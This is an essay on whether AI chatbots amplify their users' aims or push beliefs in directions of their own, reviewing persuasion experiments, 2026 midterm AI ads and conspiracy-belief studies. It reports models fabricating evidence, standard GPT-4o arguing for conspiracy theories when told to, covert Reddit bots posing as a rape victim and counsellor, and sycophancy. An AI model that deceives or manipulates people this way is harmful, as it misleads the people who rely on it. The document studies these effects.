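# Whether AI Systems Amplify Their Users' Aims or Push Beliefs in Directions of Their Own

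## What does it mean for an AI system to amplify its user, or to push in a direction of its own?

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People mostly use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT to look up facts, draft letters and talk through political or personal questions. The answers can change what people believe, and researchers disagree about what determines the direction of that change.

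Suppose a campaigner who opposes a new tram line asks a chatbot for fifty messages that will turn voters against it, then sends out the best ones. The aim is the campaigner's, and an opponent could use the same chatbot to push voters the other way. Now suppose a resident of the same town, with no strong view and no aim to advance, asks the chatbot what the tram would cost and who would ride it, reads a reasonable-looking answer, and comes away somewhat more in favour. If thousands of residents ask their own neutral questions and most of them become more supportive of the tram, their intentions can't explain the change. The cause must lie in the model, the instructions someone else gave it, or the facts about trams.

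According to the *amplification view*, which generalises from the campaigner's case, an AI system's effects on belief depend mainly on the aims of those who use or direct it. Its defenders can accept that models have quirks, as long as these matter much less than the instructions. They should expect opposite instructions to shift beliefs in opposite directions, and a different model given the same instructions to shift them in the same direction.

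The rival view holds that models have *directional tendencies*, which are systematic pushes toward certain beliefs or behaviours that persist across different users and aims. An example would be a political slant, where a model's answers consistently favour one side.

An intermediate view holds that models do have directions, but that developers and institutions choose them. On this view, the aim the resident ran into was a company's. This is plausible, but it makes the word "direct" in the amplification view too broad. If every human decision that went into a model counts as directing it, then no result could count against amplification, because people made all the decisions. The amplification view is worth testing as a claim about the people who use or deploy a finished model. Whether the developer chose a given tendency is then a separate factual question, and sometimes nobody will have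 chosen it.

### How companies build a chatbot, and who can steer it

The company that trains a model, called the developer, starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. The pretrained model can continue almost any passage in almost any voice. *Post-training* then shapes how it answers. A common method relies on human ratings, supplied by tens of thousands of people according to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). If the raters share a preference that the developer never specified, training can pass it on to the model.

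After training, people can steer the model with a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the developer or an operator (the organisation that deploys the model) places ahead of the conversation. Users usually don't see it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, acknowledges that users may be unaware of such messages and may have different goals from whoever wrote them. So if the tram company runs the chatbot on its own website and has told it to stress the benefits, the resident's drift counts as amplification of the operator's aims.

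Many chatbots also retrieve web pages while composing an answer. Under OpenAI's document, instructions in retrieved text have no authority, though the document lists malicious instructions hidden in a website among the ways a model can go wrong. A page without hidden instructions can still affect the answer through its content, so whoever publishes the pages a search returns has some influence over the answer.

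OpenAI ranks instructions for cases where they conflict. Fixed rules come first, followed by the company's own system messages, instructions from the operator (whom OpenAI calls the "developer"), the user's requests, and last, guidelines that context alone can override. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise distinguishes itself, operators and end users as the parties its model should help. Neither list includes states, but states can still steer a model through law, and OpenAI mentions local laws as one reason it might change a model's behaviour.

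The resident met the model's *default behaviour*, which is what it does when nobody has told it which side to take. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when the user or operator has stated no preference. Objectivity is a default that an explicit instruction can override, so the campaigner can switch it off by asking, while the resident gets whatever the default is. The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, had a blunter default, which *Introducing the Model Spec* lists as "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an August 2026 update to the Model Spec that clarifies, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

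These documents give some support to each view. OpenAI calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", which makes amplification a design goal. The defaults fit the intermediate view, since a company wrote them deliberately. But OpenAI also concedes that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and that a model can generalise in ways its makers did not intend. People cause such tendencies without choosing them. All of this is evidence of what OpenAI intends, and the company says its models do not yet fully match those intentions, so we can't use it to judge how large any of the effects are.

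### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* changes minds by giving reasons a person can inspect, while *manipulation* does it by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. If the campaigner's messages give the tram's projected cost and link to the budget, a voter can check the figure and decide how much it matters. If the messages invent a cost, or the chatbot works out which recipients are recently bereaved and frightens them about accidents, the voter has little to base a judgement on. Many cases fall between the two, such as a message whose facts are all true but all support one side.

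Whether a model manipulates or persuades is independent of whether it obeys its user or pushes in a direction of its own. The campaigner can ask for manipulation, and the problem is then that the model obeys. The resident's drift might come from accurate figures, fairly presented, that happen to favour the tram. OpenAI's commitment not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" addresses the campaigner's case more directly than the resident's.

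### An older argument about tools

Philosophers and historians were arguing about whether tools have directions of their own long before chatbots. The simplest position is that they don't. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, quotes Noam Chomsky's comparison of technology to a hammer, which can build a house or crush a skull and "doesn't care" which. Heyndels also reconstructs the most explicit defence of this position, by the philosopher Joseph Pitt. Pitt argues that if artefacts contained moral values, we should be able to identify those values in them empirically, and that because we can't, artefacts don't contain values. Heyndels rejects the claim that we can't. He argues that describing something as a speed bump, rather than as a lump of asphalt, requires mentioning what it is for, which observers can find out.

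Heyndels reads the neutrality thesis as the claim that technological artefacts *cannot* embody values. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim, but it does not show whether any particular chatbot pushes its users' beliefs in some direction. Such a push is easier to test for than a moral value, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after they use the chatbot.

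In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner granted that there was "obvious wisdom" in looking behind devices to the social circumstances that produce them, but held that technical things can also have political qualities themselves. His famous example is a set of low overpasses on Long Island, which the planner Robert Moses supposedly ordered to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who travelled by bus, away from Jones Beach. Gina Neff reports in *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025) that historians largely discount this story. The overpasses were low, but that does not show that Moses made them low for this reason. A bridge too low for a bus stops the bus whatever the planner intended, so showing that a technology has an effect does not show that anyone intended it, and the intermediate view needs evidence of both.

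Neff thinks that AI has a politics, one of centralisation, and points out that two American companies control 55% of the world's cloud computing capacity. This claim is about who holds power and doesn't show which way a chatbot's answers move its readers, though it suggests that a few firms could be choosing defaults for a great many people.

In *Technology and History*, the historian Melvin Kranzberg (1986) stated what is now called Kranzberg's first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." The law alone is close to unfalsifiable, but he explained more specifically that technologies have consequences well beyond their immediate purpose, and that the same technology can have different results in different settings. Rich countries banned the insecticide DDT because it harmed wildlife and they could afford substitutes. India kept using it, and malaria there fell from 100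 million cases a year to 15,000, according to World Health Organization figures Kranzberg cites. He also responded to another historian's remark that a device merely opens a door and compels nobody to enter. Kranzberg replied that an open door is an invitation, and that somebody decides which doors to open. A chatbot's default behaviour looks a lot like an open door in this sense.

The amplification view gets its name and its clearest statement from work on technology and poverty. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Kentaro Toyama argued against the hope that laptops and internet access would by themselves fix schools or governments. Toyama held that technology "multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent". On this theory, technology makes good intentions yield more good and corrupt ones more harm, and it does nothing where intent or capacity is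 missing. If its effects were additive instead, it would contribute the same benefit or harm everywhere. Toyama draws on studies of American schools in which computers helped where teaching was already strong and had no effect, or a bad one, where it was weak.

To show why equal access doesn't bring equal results, Toyama imagines giving an academic and a poor farmer the same internet-connected computer and a day to raise money for charity. The academic easily raises more, thanks to education, contacts and confidence. Chatbots somewhat weaken this half of the theory, about capacity, because a program that writes the appeal supplies part of the capacity the farmer lacked. The half about intent, which is the one at issue here, still holds.

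Farrell and Gopnik, with Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, argue that large models are *cultural and social technologies*, more like print, markets or bureaucracies than like intelligent agents. A model compresses a large body of human writing, much as a market price compresses extensive knowledge about supply and demand into one number. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

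A model can push in a direction without wanting anything, so denying that models are agents, as Farrell and colleagues do, doesn't quite support the amplification view. A model compresses its training text, which always leaves something out, and the omissions can be systematic. They note that market prices may likewise ignore the harm from carbon emissions, though markets have no opinions about carbon. They add that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training text and least accurate about rare ones, which might make culture more uniform. Their March 2025 claim that models are not agents is open to dispute, but the point about direction does not depend on it.

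### A test: argue for A, argue for B, take no side

An experiment can measure Toyama's contrast between multiplying and adding. Researchers choose a question with two sides, A and B, and ask people how far they agree with A on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign people to three groups that talk with the same model. They instruct the model to argue for A in the first group and just as forcefully for B in the second, and give it no side in the third. After the conversations, everyone answers the question again.

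Suppose the first group moves 12 points toward A and the second moves 8 points toward B. The *steerable part*, the share of the shift that follows the instruction, is (12 + 8)/2 = 10. The *lean*, the share that favours one side whatever the instruction, is (12 − 8)/2 = 2, toward A. Adding the steerable part to the lean gives the first result (2 + 10 = 12 toward A), and subtracting it from the lean gives the second (2 − 10 = −8, or 8 toward B). The steerable part changes direction with the instruction, as a multiplier would, while the lean is a constant added each time. The numbers are invented and this is not a published measure, but the split gives the two views something definite to disagree about.

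The group with no assigned side shows whether the lean also appears by default. If this group moves 2 points toward A, the default lean matches the one found in the other two groups. If it doesn't move, the asymmetry arises only when the model is arguing a case. If it moves 6 points toward A, the model pushes that way by default, and explicit instructions partly override the push.

Given these numbers, the model is a powerful tool for the campaigner, who should hardly notice its default lean. The resident gave no instruction, so unless an operator has told the model which side to take, the default lean is the only effect. A large steerable part is therefore good evidence for the amplification view when someone is directing the model, but weak evidence about everyone else.

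Studies report such shifts in percentage points or standard deviations. If support for the tram rises from 40% to 52% of voters, it has risen by 12 *percentage points*, which is a 30% increase from its original level. Researchers often also use "percentage points" for movement on a 0-to-100 scale, where an average shift of 12 does not mean that 12% of people changed sides. The *standard deviation* measures how widely answers spread around their average. If it is 30 points, a shift of 12 points is 0.4 standard deviations. Standard deviations let researchers compare studies that used different scales, but the same 12 points are 0.8 standard deviations in a group whose answers spread only half as widely.

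A lean of 2 could appear even if the model doesn't favour A. The evidence for A may be better, which gives anyone arguing for it more to use. Or opinion may have been drifting toward A anyway. A control group that chats with the model about something unrelated will reveal this drift. If that group also moves 2 points toward A, the true effects are 10 points in each direction and the lean disappears.

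Starting beliefs can also make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. Suppose people start at an average of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each conversation moves them one fifth of the way toward whichever end the model argues for. They move 12 points (a fifth of 60) when it argues for A and 8 points (a fifth of 40) when it argues for B. These shifts match the ones in the example, even though this model has no preference.

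One remedy is to give human writers the same task. If they also get 12 and 8, the lean probably comes from the topic or the audience. Another is to run a second model on the same question with similar people. If it gets 10 and 10, the topic can't explain the difference between the two models, but the comparison won't show which model, if either, is neutral.

The test can also miss the effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user more than the evidence warrants. Sycophancy pushes supporters of A toward A and supporters of B toward B, so the average may not move at all even as their views grow further apart. To detect this, a researcher has to sort people by their starting view.

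## How well does AI persuade for whoever directs it?

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers assign the model a side to argue. The model generally moves people toward that side, whichever it is, as the amplification view predicts. It is much less clear that AI persuasion changes many minds outside experiments.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports what is probably the largest of these experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, all since replaced. In each conversation, a model had two to ten turns to persuade a participant of an assigned stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the stance from 0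 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

In the average condition, people moved 9.4 points toward the stance the model argued for. The researchers balanced the issues politically, so if a model argued better for the left, for example, its stronger results there would offset its weaker ones for the right. The average therefore comes close to measuring only the part of the effect that users can steer, and it can't reveal a political lean.

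Post-training made the largest difference, raising persuasiveness by up to 51%. For the most effective method, the researchers trained a second model, called a *reward model*, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

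The companies' post-training mattered too. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They estimated that a model trained with a hundred times more computing power than the largest of the time would gain only 3.2 points. So while the user may choose what the model argues for, a company can change how persuasive it is between releases without any user asking.

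Changing the prompt made the model up to 27% more persuasive. The researchers compared a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible with prompts based on various theories of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction. Personalisation, the technique people have worried about most since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only 0.4 points on average, even when the model had the participant's age, party and reasons for their initial view.

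Hackenburg and colleagues think most of these results can be explained by *information density*, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and for 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves. The researchers randomised prompts and models rather than claims, so some other feature that varies with the number of claims could explain part of the effect.

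Many of the models' claims were wrong. The researchers used GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims, rated 81% of them accurate, and had professional fact-checkers validate the ratings. Claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions built for maximum persuasion, models shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

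When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, it made somewhat more false claims but did not become detectably more persuasive. This suggests that the errors are more likely a by-product of making many claims quickly than a source of persuasion.

### Models against human experts

For a while, models were only about as persuasive as people. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies by Hölbling and colleagues, which found no significant difference between the two. Results varied a lot between studies, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that most of this variation came from which model the researchers used, the topic, and whether the model held a conversation or wrote a single message. The pooled average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive the best models are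 in conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026 and revised in November) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could research their issues in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. Nobody told the participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

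In the first two of the four studies, the AI systems moved people by 13.9 points on average, and no individual human did better. Among participants who initially opposed the assigned stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The researchers then tried to close the gap. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at key moments. They also slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to match theirs.

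| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The coached debaters and the slowed AI tied. Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the human and AI conditions the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. The model's advantage seems to be that it can present far more material in the same quarter of an hour, which fits the *Science* result. The experiment exaggerated this advantage somewhat, because a real campaigner can paste in prepared answers. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages.

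Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations each. AI still shifted policy opinions by 5.9 points more than they did. In a separate study, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 of the firm's canvassers each tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the firm had already raised more than £800,000. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

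Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, objects that donations of fractions of a pound may not generalise to real decisions about giving. That seems right about the size of the effect, since a bonus someone received minutes ago is easier to part with than a monthly payment. The study does still show that the AI could change what people did as well as their survey answers.

The effects also fade, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to use them. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. They could no longer detect any effect on donations. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Some changes in belief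 may last longer, since a reduction in conspiracy beliefs after talking with GPT-4 persisted two months later, but a campaign that persuades people months before an election may lose most of the effect by the time they vote.

### Voters in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around real elections, randomly assigning voters in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. They also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' views of a ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. As in the *Science* study, the models persuaded mainly with relevant facts and evidence.

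Futurism's *Based Voters* reports that in the American experiment, the bot supporting Kamala Harris changed the vote of one participant in 21 (4.8%), while the bot supporting Donald Trump changed one in 35 (2.9%). Splitting these figures as in the tram example gives a steerable part of about 3.8 points and a lean of about 1 point toward Harris. The split is rough because the two bots had different audiences: a pro-Harris bot can only win over people who weren't already voting for Harris. But the direction of the effect depended mostly on which candidate the researchers assigned.

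In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both 2025 studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the bots had the most effect on people who initially opposed the candidate and in conversations about policy rather than personality. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* reports that about a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, which is close to the one-month figure in the *Science* study.

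In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-wing ones, a difference that did not come from the instructions. It appeared "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", as Vargiu and Nai put it in a passage that Nature Asia (2025) quotes. They suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in the models' knowledge. Two campaigns can therefore give a model the same instructions for opposing candidates and get messages that differ in accuracy. The result does not establish that models prefer left-wing candidates or argue for them more persuasively.

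### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli looks for evidence that AI persuasion helped campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and finds none. Campaigns should have benefited by now if AI can persuade this well and anyone can buy access to it.

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount for the 2024 cycle, and Republican-affiliated groups ran 90% of the ads, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The true total is probably higher. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes finding such ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and looking for AI visuals, which misses ads nobody recognised. Searching for disclaimers doesn't help much, since more than 70% of AI campaign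 videos carried none, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

Tadepalli points out that Republicans did most of this spending and lost heavily, and that campaigns admitted the ads weren't very effective. But these ads are a poor test of what the experiments measured. Viewers can't have a conversation with a video, and in the *Science* study a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Several of the best-known ads also weren't meant to supply facts. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike fake of James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate in Texas, says Jesus was a "radical feminist". Inventing quotes for an opponent is manipulation, and AI mostly makes it cheaper to produce.

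Some of the ads may have hurt the people who paid for them. FiftyPlusOne cites growing evidence that AI-generated campaign ads can backfire, and a May 2026 poll in which 16% of registered voters called AI mostly good and 35% mostly bad. If so, the ads had the opposite effect from the one their users intended, which the amplification view would not predict.

Chatbots that text voters are closer to the experiments. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* explains that a person usually writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who used chatbots to text voters despite being "personally pretty against AI."

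Most voters didn't reply to AI texts. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, told NPR that 5–10% of people respond, but also that the firm had sent two and a half million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about 1%, though the firm may not count every reply as a conversation. CMOtech reports figures from other vendors, including a 2% response rate for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts. Tadepalli cites one campaign where 1.7% responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

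A rough calculation suggests that, at rates like these, even a persuasive model would gain a campaign few votes. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters, 1.7% of them (1,700 people) reply, and 170 to 340 of those have a long conversation. If the bot changes one vote in 21, as the pro-Harris bot did, the campaign gains between 8 and 16 votes. Shorter conversations might add a few more, though people who answer a candidate's texts may already support that candidate. A model twice as persuasive would still gain no more than about 32 votes from the long conversations.

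Tadepalli considers the election results the strongest evidence that AI messages didn't change many minds. If they had, the party that used them most should have beaten its polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because polling errors have many causes. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) found that polls in the last three weeks had Democrats ahead nationally by about 9 points, when they were on course to win by about 14. Morris attributes most of the miss to turnout models, saying that pollsters reached a politically representative group of people but misjudged which of them would vote. In *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*, Stevenson (2026) quotes the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos as saying that late developments in a campaign can also make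 the result differ from the polls.

Polling errors also can't reveal early persuasion. If an ad changed someone's mind in September, the final polls would already have included the effect, so only persuasion in the last days would show up as an error. The results therefore make a huge last-minute swing caused by Republican AI messages hard to believe, but a half-point effect could easily go unnoticed within a five-point miss. Nobody can observe how the same election would have gone without the ads. A campaign could find out much more by having a chatbot text a random half of its list and surveying both halves afterwards.

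It may be too early to tell. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* recalls that the Trump campaign appeared to be neglecting data and digital advertising in 2016, and outsiders learned only later how heavily it had relied on them. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may likewise not become known until 2027 or later. A hidden technique can also be useless, so this is a reason to withhold judgement, not evidence that something worked.

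### Covert influence operations

Governments and their contractors have tried to use AI for propaganda too. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China, Iran and elsewhere that used ChatGPT. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Tadepalli calls such operations "hilariously" ineffective and notes that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

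These operations used models from 2023 and 2024, so their failure is not strong evidence about what newer models can do. A company can report only the operations it catches, and an operation that leaves hundreds of identical-sounding posts and attracts no real readers may be easier to catch than an effective one. The scale measures spread, not whether the few people who read the posts believed them.

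Linch describes a case with a very different result. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran accounts powered by GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. They also used false identities, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated the quality of similar arguments by GPT-4o, and their ratings placed it at only about the 78th percentile.

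The Reddit experiment shows that AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory. But people come to that forum to read long arguments against their own views and to announce when one has convinced them, and propagandists and campaigns usually lack such a willing audience.

### Getting people to talk

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is the "easy" part and getting their attention is the hard part. Tadepalli makes much the same argument. People who sign up for a study have volunteered their attention and may not hold their beliefs very strongly, whereas a canvasser has to get someone's attention before they close the door.

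In the expert study, policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and participants received about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that in mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than its quality.

The suggestion that participants hold only weak beliefs has less support. In both studies, models converted many people who began on the other side, and in the expert study the AI's advantage over human persuaders held in 45 of 49 subgroups. These results don't cover people who would never join such a study, who may well be the hardest to persuade.

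Human persuaders also compete for scarce attention, so the bottleneck reduces what AI can do without necessarily removing its advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign, but it wouldn't let the campaign swing an election at will. The saving also depends on how many people reply. At 8 to 16 votes per 100,000 texts, a campaign would match the $100 figure only if each text cost about one cent.

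Linch lowers the estimate of AI's persuasive ability itself, to somewhere between an average person and an average professional, because of the gap between experiments and the world. The estimate is lower partly because Linch defines persuasion to include attracting attention, building relationships and starting new movements, none of which the experiments test. It is reasonable for persuasion in that broad sense, though it rests more on an impression of the world than on measurement, and people are least likely to notice persuasion when it is covert and successful. The experiments still support the narrower claim that a model can usually persuade better than a professional when it already has someone's attention in a text conversation.

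Sometimes the model already has people's attention. People ask chatbots an estimated 650,000 political questions every week, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. (The estimate comes from an AI-marketing company, in research that a Democratic-aligned public relations firm commissioned, and both have reasons to prefer a large number.) These users start the conversation, so nobody has to get them to answer a text. Campaigns are looking for ways to influence the answers, but they can't write the chatbots' instructions. The difficulty of getting attention therefore limits an outside campaigner much more than a company whose chatbot people already use. It would also matter less for stealth persuasion, where the arguments appear during ordinary use, as in an eight-week field experiment on users who had not asked for them.

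### Who gains when everyone has the same tool

Toyama's theory implies that equal access to AI may not make political contests fairer. Suppose one campaign can hold 10,000 conversations and its rival 1,000, and each conversation has a one in 25 chance of changing a vote. On average, the first campaign gains 400 votes and the second 40, a difference of 360. If both switch to the same model, one that is twice as persuasive, they gain 800 and 80, and the difference doubles to 720. The advantage goes to the side that can get more people into a conversation, which usually takes money, a large contact list or a platform of its own.

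In real contests, repeated conversations with the same voters probably bring diminishing returns, and a cheap tool might let the poorer campaign catch up in the number of conversations it holds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that small charities and grassroots activists could compete better against well-funded rivals. A group that could never have hired champion debaters can now use an AI that is more persuasive than they are. AI seems to make skill in argument less scarce, but it does much less to extend a campaign's reach, so when both sides have the model, the outcome depends more on reach.

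Some firms that text voters for campaigns reject generative AI. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressives, told NPR that the risks, including false information, outweigh the benefits. Josh Justice of the texting platform Peerly considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. If less careful competitors use it, they gain any advantage it offers.

Sticking to accurate claims can also make a campaign less persuasive. In the maximum-persuasion conditions of the *Science* study, a model made about 22 claims per conversation, and between six and seven of them were inaccurate. If an honest campaign deleted those, and each claim really is worth 0.3 points, it would lose about 2 points out of 15.9. That is probably an upper limit, because the campaign could replace them with true claims. A dishonest campaign gains less from the false claims themselves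 than from not having to check anything, and it may gain more from hiding who is speaking, as the accounts on Reddit did.

Companies could have their models refuse such uses, but people could still turn to the small Llama model, which anyone can download and run without a company's safeguards. With the reward model added, it was as persuasive as one of the leading commercial models of 2024.

The companies that supply the best models may gain influence even if every campaign has equal access to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier can tilt a contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for. A campaigner is at a disadvantage if the model refuses their request, or argues only weakly for their position, but does what their opponent asks. The experiments mostly avoided this problem because the researchers chose the stances and the models argued for them.

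## Is AI more persuasive when it argues for what is true?

If true claims are more persuasive than false ones, AI that makes arguments easy to produce favours accuracy, whoever uses it. Both sides in the tram dispute could flood the town with AI-written messages, but the side with the better case would gain more from them. Without this *truth advantage*, AI helps people who are willing to mislead as much as people who aren't.

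Arguing for the truth could plausibly make an AI more or less persuasive. True claims tend to have more and better evidence behind them, and people find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. But few people can check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation, and if a claim only has to look like evidence, a persuader who is free to invent facts can always produce one that supports its case.

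In the terms of the tram experiment, a truth advantage is a lean toward accurate beliefs. It might come from listeners, who may find false cases less convincing, or from the model, which may argue for falsehoods badly or refuse to argue for them. Listeners' resistance would work against any model, but a model's poor arguments or refusals help only if the person trying to mislead listeners has to use that model.

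### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Hopes that AI persuasion might favour the truth rest largely on an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024). In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence tailored to their reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This was surprising because influential theories held that such beliefs meet psychological needs and so resist counterevidence. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false.

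In a later paper, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), the same researchers removed possible causes of this effect one at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. A standard conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief by 10.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect stayed about the same when they told people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, or told the model to inform rather than persuade. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, it used stories and appeals to feeling, and the effect dropped to 3.8 points. These comparisons could reliably detect only differences of more than half the original effect, so some of the other factors may have smaller effects.

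In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

So people who believe conspiracy theories do respond to evidence, or at least to something that looks like it. But these experiments can't show whether the evidence has to be true to persuade them, because the model always argued against the theory and could do so without making anything up.

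### The same model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, covered three of these experiments under a bleaker title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

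Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned them to a model that promoted the theory or one that debunked it. In every experiment but the third, they told the model that it could invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and only 2% true, so participants who became more confident in their theory were nearly always becoming less accurate.

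The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model debunked it. The steerable part is therefore (13.6 + 12.1)/2 = 12.85 points, and the lean is (13.6 − 12.1)/2 = 0.75 points toward the conspiracy theory. This lean is statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from about half a point against the theories to two points in their favour.

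Standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, did much the same. It argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. One participant was 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and 99% confident after a conversation in which GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence. Few people moved that far, but the average effects in the two directions were again nearly equal.

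| Version of GPT-4o | Told to promote | Told to debunk | Steerable part | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 12.9 | 0.8 toward the theory |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 away from it |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 away from it |

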